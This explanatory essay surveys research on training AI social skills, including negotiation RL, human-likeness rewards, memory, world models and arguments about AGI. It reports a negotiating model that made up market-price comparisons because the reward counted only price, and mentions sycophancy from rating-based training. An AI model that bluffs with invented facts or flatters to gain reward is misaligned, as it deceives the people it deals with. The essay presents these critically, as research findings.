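Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score code but not a message to a friend who cancelled dinner. The message's effect may show only weeks later, when she does or doesn't suggest another day, and by then other messages and her own circumstances have also affected the outcome. Her immediate reaction is easier to record but can mislead, because people often like flattering replies that do them no good, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Trust is even harder to score because it depends on what someone does over a long time, including when nobody is checking.

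The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* summarises an interview in which Pachocki discusses extending reinforcement learning from easily checked subjects to longer tasks. This would solve only part of the problem, because longer tasks often still produce a result that can be checked, such as a working program.

Gong and colleagues tried to get around it by scoring single remarks within a simulated conversation. Their method starts from something the small model actually said. A larger model proposes two alternatives, one that says the same thing more briefly and one that may change the approach, for example by accepting a limit the other person has mentioned. A simulated partner then answers the original remark and both alternatives. To judge the answers, the software measures how much more probable the text of the speaker's goal has become:

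gain = s(after the reply) − s(before the remark)

where s is the average log-probability that the small model gives to the words of the goal. If the goal is to meet at the weekend, an answer like "Sunday works" should raise s. The software picks the alternative with the most gain per token, and the larger model uses it to give feedback on each token of the original remark.

This training raised the model's goal score in SOTOPIA from 4.3 to 5.6 out of 10. Instructing the untrained model to be concise achieved more than a quarter of that gain, raising the score to 4.7. The method's weakness is that it looks only one reply ahead. Gong and colleagues point out that a short promise can get a cooperative answer and a high score while leaving it unclear what the two people have agreed, and that any resulting misunderstanding would come out only later.

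### Six negotiation games

Negotiation is easier to score because a deal has a value. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this to train social reasoning directly in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, with a method they call SocialRL. They began with Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion weights, and six kinds of interaction. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the two sides haggle over a price. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, including salary and workplace. In Calendar, the model arranges a meeting at a time that suits the person it represents. Each side has private preferences that the other has to work out.

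The model gets one reward between 0 and 1 when the interaction ends, and none along the way. For a buyer on Craigslist, the reward is

r = (listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − target price)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Suppose the listing price is $275 and the buyer's private target is $209. Paying $275 earns 0, paying $242 earns 0.5, and paying $209 or less earns 1. Before training, the model opened with an offer of $209, gave way and paid the full $275. After training, it offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250 and bought the item for $190.

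Hua and colleagues first trained a separate model for each game, then trained a single model on all six games in turn. The table gives the average rewards on scenarios not used in training.

| Game | Before training | Six specialists | Single model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
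| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

A very small model therefore scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on average, by 0.014. That lead comes entirely from Calendar and Marketplace, and the small model scored lower in Deal-or-No-Deal and Job Interview. It was also trained on these particular games, while GPT-5.2 is a general assistant. GPT-5.5, a later general model, beat both by a wide margin, so ordinary progress in large models had already produced more of this skill than the special training gave the small one.

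In Marketplace, 62 per cent of the model's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay before this training, and almost none did afterwards. Hua and colleagues attribute such habits to the training that makes assistants open and agreeable. Anthropic offers a similar explanation for why Claudius gave so much away.

Reinforcement learning could not produce every improvement by itself. Before training, the Craigslist buyer opened below its own target in only 3 per cent of games, so there were few low offers to reinforce, and training on the reward alone failed. The researchers first had to train the model to imitate examples of better bargaining, which raised the share of low openings to 71 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 78 per cent and made the buyer slower to concede.

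After the imitation stage, the buyer also mentioned market prices or similar items in 30 per cent of its messages, up from 4 per cent. The game contains no information about other prices, so the buyer had made up some of these comparisons. The reward in the next stage counts only the price, so a bluff that works scores as well as an honest argument, even though a person who bargained this way with friends would soon lose their trust.

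### One skill or six?

A model that learned a general social skill from practising one game should also get better at others. Hua and colleagues trained one model on each of six games and tested every model on all six, which gives 30 cases where a model was tested on a game it hadn't practised.

The largest effects were between the two games about prices. Practising Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and practising Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Practising Job Interview, which has the most varied bargaining, produced smaller gains in four of the other five games. Practising Calendar lowered the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311.

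Averaging the published scores over all 30 combinations gives a gain of only 0.004, compared with 0.23 on the game the model had practised. Without the two price combinations, the average is slightly negative (−0.013). These specialists learned something much closer to six narrow skills than to one general skill, even though in every game they came to concede less and protect what mattered most.

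The single model's results give some evidence for a shared skill. It trained on Calendar first, and its Calendar score in checks during training rose from 0.62 to 0.76 while it practised dividing items and camping supplies. In the final test, it did much better at Calendar than the Calendar specialist. But the results also depended on the order of training, which Hua and colleagues chose based on which games had helped or harmed others. The average score was 0.627 with their order, about 0.58 with a random order and 0.56 with a deliberately bad one. If all six games shared a skill, the order should matter less.

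A model that did well at all six games would still have shown only part of social competence. Every game has a fixed end and a known value for each outcome, and the reward covers only the model's own side. None involves comforting someone, keeping a secret for a third person, or noticing that someone doesn't want to negotiate.

In a related experiment on theory of mind, Hua and colleagues told the untrained model to write down what the other side wanted, choose a move and predict the response. Its average reward in four of the games fell from 0.454 to 0.353. They then trained it on examples in which GPT-5.2 had written out the same steps, and the reward rose to 0.546, compared with 0.500 after training on GPT-5.2's moves alone. Trained models that better predicted the other side's next action earned more, but those that better identified its preferences did not. This is a correlation among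 a few models, but it fits the distinction between understanding someone and being able to act on that understanding.

Training on tools may carry over to conversation more readily. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the conversation and left the weights of the two models unchanged. The model sends each remark as a request to a tool and receives the other person's answer as the tool's result. Its earlier reasoning stays in its input, whereas ordinary chat drops it after every turn. The table compares this format with ordinary chat in which the model also reasons before each reply.

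| Task | Qwen3.8-Flash, chat | Qwen, tool format | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat | DeepSeek, tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals, out of 10 | 8.19 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support, out of 4 | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Donation obtained, out of $2 | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

In three emotional-support scenarios, models asked questions that brought out new information in 13 of 18 conversations with the tool format, compared with 2 of 18 with the chat format. Chen and colleagues chose those scenarios because the tool format had helped there, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere.

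Keeping the reasoning explains only part of the gain. When Qwen kept its reasoning in an ordinary chat, it still did worse on all four tasks than with the tool format. The rest of the gain likely comes from developers having trained these models heavily to use tools. That training rewards trying something, looking at the result and adjusting, and the tool format probably brings out the same habit in conversation. Chen and colleagues did not vary the training, so they cannot confirm this. If it is right, some social ability comes from training that had nothing to do with people, and low scores in an ordinary chat understate what the models can do. However, the partners were simulated, as in Hua and colleagues' games.

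### Training a model to sound human

Judges in San Diego relied mostly on style to tell people from machines, and developers can train for style. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built a reward from 557 of the San Diego games. They had GPT-5 guess which witness was human in each game and list its reasons, then reduced thousands of reasons to a short list of traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style". GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. A simple statistical model then found the weights that best separated people from machines:

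score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

where a₁ to a₁₆ are the ratings, w₁ to w₁₆ the weights and b a constant. This score classified 77 per cent of the conversations correctly.

The researchers next had various models play patients talking to a doctor, and paired conversations that had clearly different scores. They trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. To test one of them, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, they asked 69 people to play the doctor and chat with two artificial patients at a time. The trained version's win rate for seeming more human was 62 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the same model before training and 34 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. No real patient took part, so the result doesn't show that anyone would mistake the model for a person.

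The model's biggest change was toward brief, casual replies, the trait with the largest weight. Its score rose slightly on one test of emotional intelligence and fell slightly on another. Some of the smaller models improved on those tests, but the larger ones did not. Evidently, a developer can make a model seem more human without making it better at understanding people.

The reward might even work against social competence. Asking natural follow-up questions has a negative weight in the score, probably because the models in San Diego asked more follow-up questions than the students did. Hasan and colleagues warn that negative weights make single traits harder to interpret, because each weight reflects only how well the trait separated people from machines in these games. A model trained strictly to maximize this score would type in lower case and avoid asking follow-up questions.

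### Memory: notes, long inputs and new weights

All the training described so far ends before anyone uses the model. To deal with a friend over several years, a system also has to retain what it learns during use, and current systems do this in three ways.

The cheapest is to store notes and search them, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated households of LUDIUS. Software converts the new message and each note into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

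similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

where q is the vector for the message and n the vector for a note. The notes with the highest similarity go into the model's input. What gets lost is whatever nobody wrote down and whatever the search fails to match. A remark made in March may explain a silence in June without sharing any of its subject matter, and a note such as "she was upset about work" leaves out how she said it.

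Another way is to keep the whole record in the input, so that nothing has to be chosen in advance. But the computation grows steeply with length. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons, and a record ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Eventually the harness has to cut or summarise the record, and how it does so can greatly affect performance, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. Even when the record is complete, the model may not use it well. The models that did worse when instructions arrived in pieces had the entire conversation in their input.

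Changing the weights after deployment would be continual learning in the full sense. In the simplest form, each adjustment is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the weights, L measures the error on the new material, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in L refers to what the model could already do, so an adjustment that helps with the new task can damage an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

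Hua and colleagues' single model became somewhat worse at bargaining while it practised dividing items. Its Craigslist score fell from 0.61 to 0.49, then recovered to 0.57 after it practised bargaining again. To limit such losses, they tested every version of the model on all the games it had practised so far and kept the best. They also tried a method that needed less computation, in which one student model learned from all the specialists at once. After 60 training steps, the student had gained on average 93 per cent of the specialists' advantage, but its average reward of 0.597 was lower than that of the model trained on one game after another.

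These remedies require knowing in advance which skills to protect and having a score for each. An assistant in daily use has neither, because its users differ and nobody scores its relationships with them. It would also have to learn from far fewer examples. Each specialist's training could run for 200 steps with 144 examples per step, or 28,800 examples for a single game, whereas a person may learn from one bad purchase not to reveal the most they would pay.

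OpenAI is working on continual learning, which Pachocki called "the thing that we're building" in March 2026, according to *What adds up to a model like GPT5*. Developers also release new models every few months, and these can include lessons from the previous ones. A company's models can slowly learn as a group this way, but an assistant doesn't gain lasting experience of one particular person.

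### World models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that better training of language models is the wrong route, partly because text carries so little of what people learn through their senses. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which develops world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions, and learns to do this mainly from video and other sensor data.

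Predicting every pixel of the next moment would waste effort on details such as the exact movement of leaves. LeCun's approach therefore predicts a summary. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and another, the predictor, uses these to guess the numbers for a hidden part. Training reduces the distance

|P(E(x)) − E(y)|

where E is the encoder, P the predictor, x the visible part and y the hidden part. The encoder could cheat by giving every video the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless, so the designers have to prevent that. In one common solution, a slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the numbers for y.

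V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, shows how such a model can act. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could predict the effects of an arm's movements. For each task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring it closest to the picture, and repeats the process with a new camera image. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects.

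That result is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from the abilities in dispute. The robot arm's task involved no conversation, and its goal was chosen for it. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after the team connected it to a language model, which suggests that world models may supplement current techniques rather than replace them. They would be most useful for predicting physical results, such as what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven, which is where the café in Stockholm went wrong. Predicting how a barista will respond to a suggestion to cook eggs that way is a different problem, which Meta's robot arm experiments did not address.

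## Arguments from principle for and against current methods

Yann LeCun's case for world models rests partly on arguments that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, no matter how much developers improve them. In an April lecture, he said the industry's bet that they will reach it was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). An argument from principle doesn't depend on how any particular model performs, so it could settle questions that experiments leave open. But it can go out of date if it relies on a description of the methods that is no longer accurate.

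LeCun argues that new methods are needed. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Other critics draw broader conclusions. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that nobody could train a humanlike system in a realistic amount of time.

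### Conversation as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, set out their argument in four steps:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs carry out mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. A machine with AGI would have to reproduce it.
4. Therefore no machine can have AGI.

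They give three reasons for the first step. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough training data. The words alone don't determine what a speaker means, because much of the meaning is implicit.

One of the conditions they have in mind is the Markov property, which a process has if its next state depends only on its present one. Dialogue lacks it, since a friend's excuse may make sense only given something she said last week. But a language model doesn't need dialogue to have the property in this simple form, because its prediction depends on all the earlier text in its input, and a harness can add notes from previous weeks to that input.

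Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely more on another property, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run has the same average as many separate runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Yet a player who starts with $100 and has one good round and one bad one ends up with $90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Nearly everyone who keeps playing loses almost all their money, even though the average across players rises.

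They think human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, and that this undermines machine learning. Training looks for a model f with a low average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right output and ℓ the size of the error. A low average on the examples guarantees good results only on new cases from the same distribution, that is, cases that arise with the same probabilities. People keep changing what they talk about and what they want, so the distribution keeps shifting and the guarantee lapses.

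A method can succeed without a guarantee, however. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a line of arithmetic predicts how it will go. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems are different because they lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on conversation having too few patterns to learn from, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was such a sequence. The reversed customs in the LUDIUS household-robot test were too, and models almost always followed them.

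Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes two other objections to the argument. First, Landgrebe and Smith do not prove that mathematicians have already found every type of model, so the lack of a suitable known type does not show that none is possible. Second, and more importantly, they require predictions of human behaviour more exact than people could make. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which requires only the same results. An AGI would need only to perform within the human range, much as a self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, not provably safe.

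This second point is more damaging because Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation. On their own account, then, a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete model of it. Training searches for any set of weights that gives good enough results. It does not begin with a model of the brain, which weakens the possible reply that engineers would need one to copy this ability.

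Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that others cite against them. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. The audit found serious faults in 59 per cent of the problems, and showed that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised answers make models look better than they are, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks are not evidence for their own thesis.

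### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what Rapaport found missing, a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike system from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something b that a person did in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

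Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random choice. If 50 out of 1,000 behaviours would be humanlike, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the engineer needs to beat that rate only by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The search may also fail most of the time.

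The other conditions favor the engineer just as much. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can draw them at random from the true distribution and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists.

Their proof works by contradiction and uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, which means that no method can do it without the time required growing explosively as the strings get longer. (Formally the problem is NP-hard, so this conclusion relies on the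 standard but unproved belief that such problems have no fast solution.)

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program did better than guessing, the first case would be true. If repeated attempts never produced such a program, the second case would almost certainly be true. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since no fast solution exists, there is no fast learning method either.

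Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems humanlike until somebody tests it rigorously.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof uses labelled strings unrelated to people, so it assumes a learning method that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. Such data could include the output of a cryptographic function designed to have no learnable pattern. The theorem therefore rules out only a fast method for learning everything, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

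Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for photographs". Every step still applies, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than mid-grey. Machines can learn to classify real photographs because the photographs have structure, and because some networks have an inductive bias (a built-in tendency to find certain patterns sooner than others) that suits this structure.

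Human behaviour is structured too. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and most sentences follow a grammar. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that the structured data people produce are hard to learn from. One possible argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results look random. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that the learning problem may become much easier if their written working is among the examples.

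The theorem's assumptions suggest a further difficulty. If human thought is computation, a child is a learning system that comes to behave like the people around it within a few years. The theorem is compatible with this only because a child learns from human data rather than every possible kind of data, and because evolution has given children helpful biases. It remains open whether engineers can find biases that work as well, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that they can.

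### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way a language model writes, adding one token at a time to its own input. In the version that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to LeCun and others, every step carries the same small chance e of an error, the errors are independent, and a single error spoils the answer. The chance that an answer of n steps is correct is then

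P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent, so long answers would almost always be wrong if the assumptions held.

Even under these assumptions, a small improvement in accuracy would make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that the chance of success falls to one half after n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it would make the feasible task ten times as long.

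The assumption of a uniform error rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates a few key tokens, where the answer can go wrong, from the many that grammar and context almost determine. If 10 tokens in 100 each carry a 1 per cent risk of error and the others carry none, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

Self-correction changes the formula itself, because a later step can then depend on an earlier mistake by repairing it. Liu and Meng, as *Correction and Corruption* (2026) reports, describe repeated revision with two rates. Let γ be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong in one step, and c the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Applied to a chain of reasoning, the probability p of being on the right track changes at each step as follows:

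pₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₜ + c(1 − pₜ)

If c is zero, this is LeCun's formula, with γ in place of e. If c is above zero, p levels off at c/(c + γ). With γ = 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance of repairing an error at each step, it levels off at 0.1/0.11, or 91 per cent. The system is right 91 per cent of the time after both 100 and 1,000 steps, whereas LeCun's formula gives 37 per cent after 100 steps.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models are poor at repairing their own errors without outside help. They have to detect an error, locate it and fix it, and they can fail at any of these steps. The paper also suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. If a stronger model made a tenth as many errors but was also a tenth as likely to repair each one, c/(c + γ) would still be 91 per cent, though the decline to that level would take longer.

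An error can also make later errors more likely, so it is too optimistic to assume that errors are independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a failure rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and the factor is 1.02, the hundredth step fails about 7 per cent of the time. The illustration is not fitted to data, but experimental results are consistent with it. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on long repetitive tasks accumulated faster than independence would predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of a product better when they were given the correct earlier digits than when they had written those digits themselves. One explanation the paper considers is that after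 writing a wrong digit, a model continues with text that fits a wrong answer.

So the outcome depends on how often errors are caught. Outside checks help most, and current methods include them. The Riemann proof was first about 17 million lines of code. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of an undetected error, the proof would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. It was correct because Lean rejects faulty steps, so they can be replaced before they affect the rest of the proof.

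LeCun's argument holds up better in conversation, where no such checker exists and some errors can't be undone. A model can revise its reply to the friend who cancelled dinner any number of times before sending it, but once it has sent "but your office is closed", it can only apologise. Models that received instructions in pieces, guessed too early and then built on the guess made compounding errors of this kind.

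### Is text enough?

LeCun's other argument compares a language model's training data with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, gives his figures. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At 3 bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100.

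A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the total is

57,600,000 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The sum is right, but equal volume proves very little. If 100 terabytes were enough for a child, the comparison would suggest that the model has enough too. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. By LeCun's figures, a minute looking at a blank wall delivers 120 megabytes, as much as 40 million tokens of text or roughly 300 novels. And children who are born blind learn to talk and reason without any of the 115 terabytes. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun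 answers that "for blind children, it's touch", but he gives no figure for touch. If touch carries much less data than sight, volume can't be what matters.

A better argument is that text may leave gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world. A child sees the results of its own actions thousands of times, as when it pushes a cup off a table, but writers rarely record that cups fall. An AI café manager's suggestion of cooking eggs in a high-speed oven looks like the result of such a gap. This would justify adding other kinds of data, which developers already do. Leading models train on images and sound as well as text, and they learn from the results of running code and using tools. LeCun's conclusion about text alone is compatible with these methods.

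The figures also imply that people learn from language far more efficiently than models do, a problem he emphasizes less. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text on the internet, yet people learn to converse from a tiny fraction of that. This difference could matter a great deal for a system that has to get to know one particular friend.

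### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning. They imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

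Bender and Koller use "form" for the marks or sounds of language, and "meaning" for the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because it has access to only one side of this relation and nobody can learn a relation from one side alone. Landgrebe and Smith make a closely related claim, that words alone don't determine what a speaker means.

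The doubtful step is the one about learning from one side. In his paper on van Rooij's theorem, Guerzhoy mentions his earlier reply, which uses the history of physics as evidence on whether a learner with suitable biases could come to predict physical processes. Physicists have often worked out the properties of things they could not see from patterns in their measurements. An octopus that looked for the simplest explanation of thousands of messages about storms, coconuts and leaking roofs might similarly arrive at something like a model of an island. Whether that would work depends on how much structure the messages contain, which a thought experiment can't settle.

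Experiments have since given a partial answer. A current model can suggest what to do with sticks and a bear because people have written about both. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose octopus had no such messages to learn from. Zhu and colleagues found more telling evidence inside two models, which kept separate internal records of what a character believed and what was true, although they had learned from text. Such records go beyond patterns among words, but they don't amount to knowing what a stick feels like.

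The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller restricted it to training on form alone and allowed that other data could supply some meaning. A model that has learned from captioned pictures, or from seeing whether its code runs, has had access to some of what the words or code mean.

If the octopus gave A good advice every time, the dispute would be about whether good advice requires understanding, which is a separate question from whether the octopus is competent.

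### What a transformer can compute

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a prompt describes five cups, a ball under one of them and a long list of swaps. A model that must immediately answer where the ball ends up has to combine all the swaps within those layers, however many there are. Computer scientists have proved, under assumptions that most theorists accept, that no transformer of a given size can do this for lists of every length.

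Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. The model records where the ball is after the first swap, reads that back, works out the second, and so on, so no single step is hard. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of tractable problems.

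This refutes the idea that the architecture itself prevents long chains of reasoning. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Landgrebe and Smith make the same point about an older result, the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the theorem gives no reason to think training on finite data will find this network. They also object that it assumes a fixed function, whereas what counts as a good reply in conversation keeps changing.

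They make a similar point about the most general argument for AGI, that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. The second premise is a conjecture. Even if it is true, simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

Even if weights exist that would give a model a skill, training may not find them. For example, there were weights that made Qwen3-4B open a negotiation with a low offer, but training on the reward alone failed to find them, and the model first had to imitate examples of better bargaining. For social competence, the important question is therefore whether developers can supply the right examples and rewards, which theorems about computing power do not address.

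### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, leave mechanisms aside. In this comment, published in *Nature* in February, four researchers at UC San Diego argue that AGI has already arrived. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests there.) Their argument has three premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.
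2. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and the same standard should apply to machines.
3. The behaviour of the best language models meets that standard.

Erika Johnson, describing the article for the university, says it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the standard can't require because hardly any human achieves it. The four researchers put the leading models of the time on the second tier. They also deny that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working.

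The oldest objection to judging intelligence by behaviour is the look-up table, which the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981. A machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length would behave exactly like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up entries. The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this example against the San Diego group in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He writes that the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who programmed the table.

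No such table could exist, because there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different texts of 1,000 characters, given 30 possible characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, because the example shows that good behaviour is possible in principle without intelligence. He adds that an unintelligent system need not be so large, citing language models as proof, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. Size does matter for judging real machines, because a system small enough to exist can't be reading all its answers from a list if it answers questions nobody has asked before.

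Maudlin's comment contains a better argument. Inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation, which should take into account everything known about the system. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers from a machine are weaker evidence of other abilities than good answers from a person, because a machine's abilities can be as uneven as GPT-5's were on the ten-ability test. This is a reason to test machines more widely than people, but it doesn't show that the machines would fail.

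Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that token prediction is enough to explain language models' behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Engineers know that the models work this way, whereas nobody fully understands how human minds work. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for. No machine could meet that condition, because every machine's behaviour results from its mechanism. The same reasoning would imply that people were not intelligent either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

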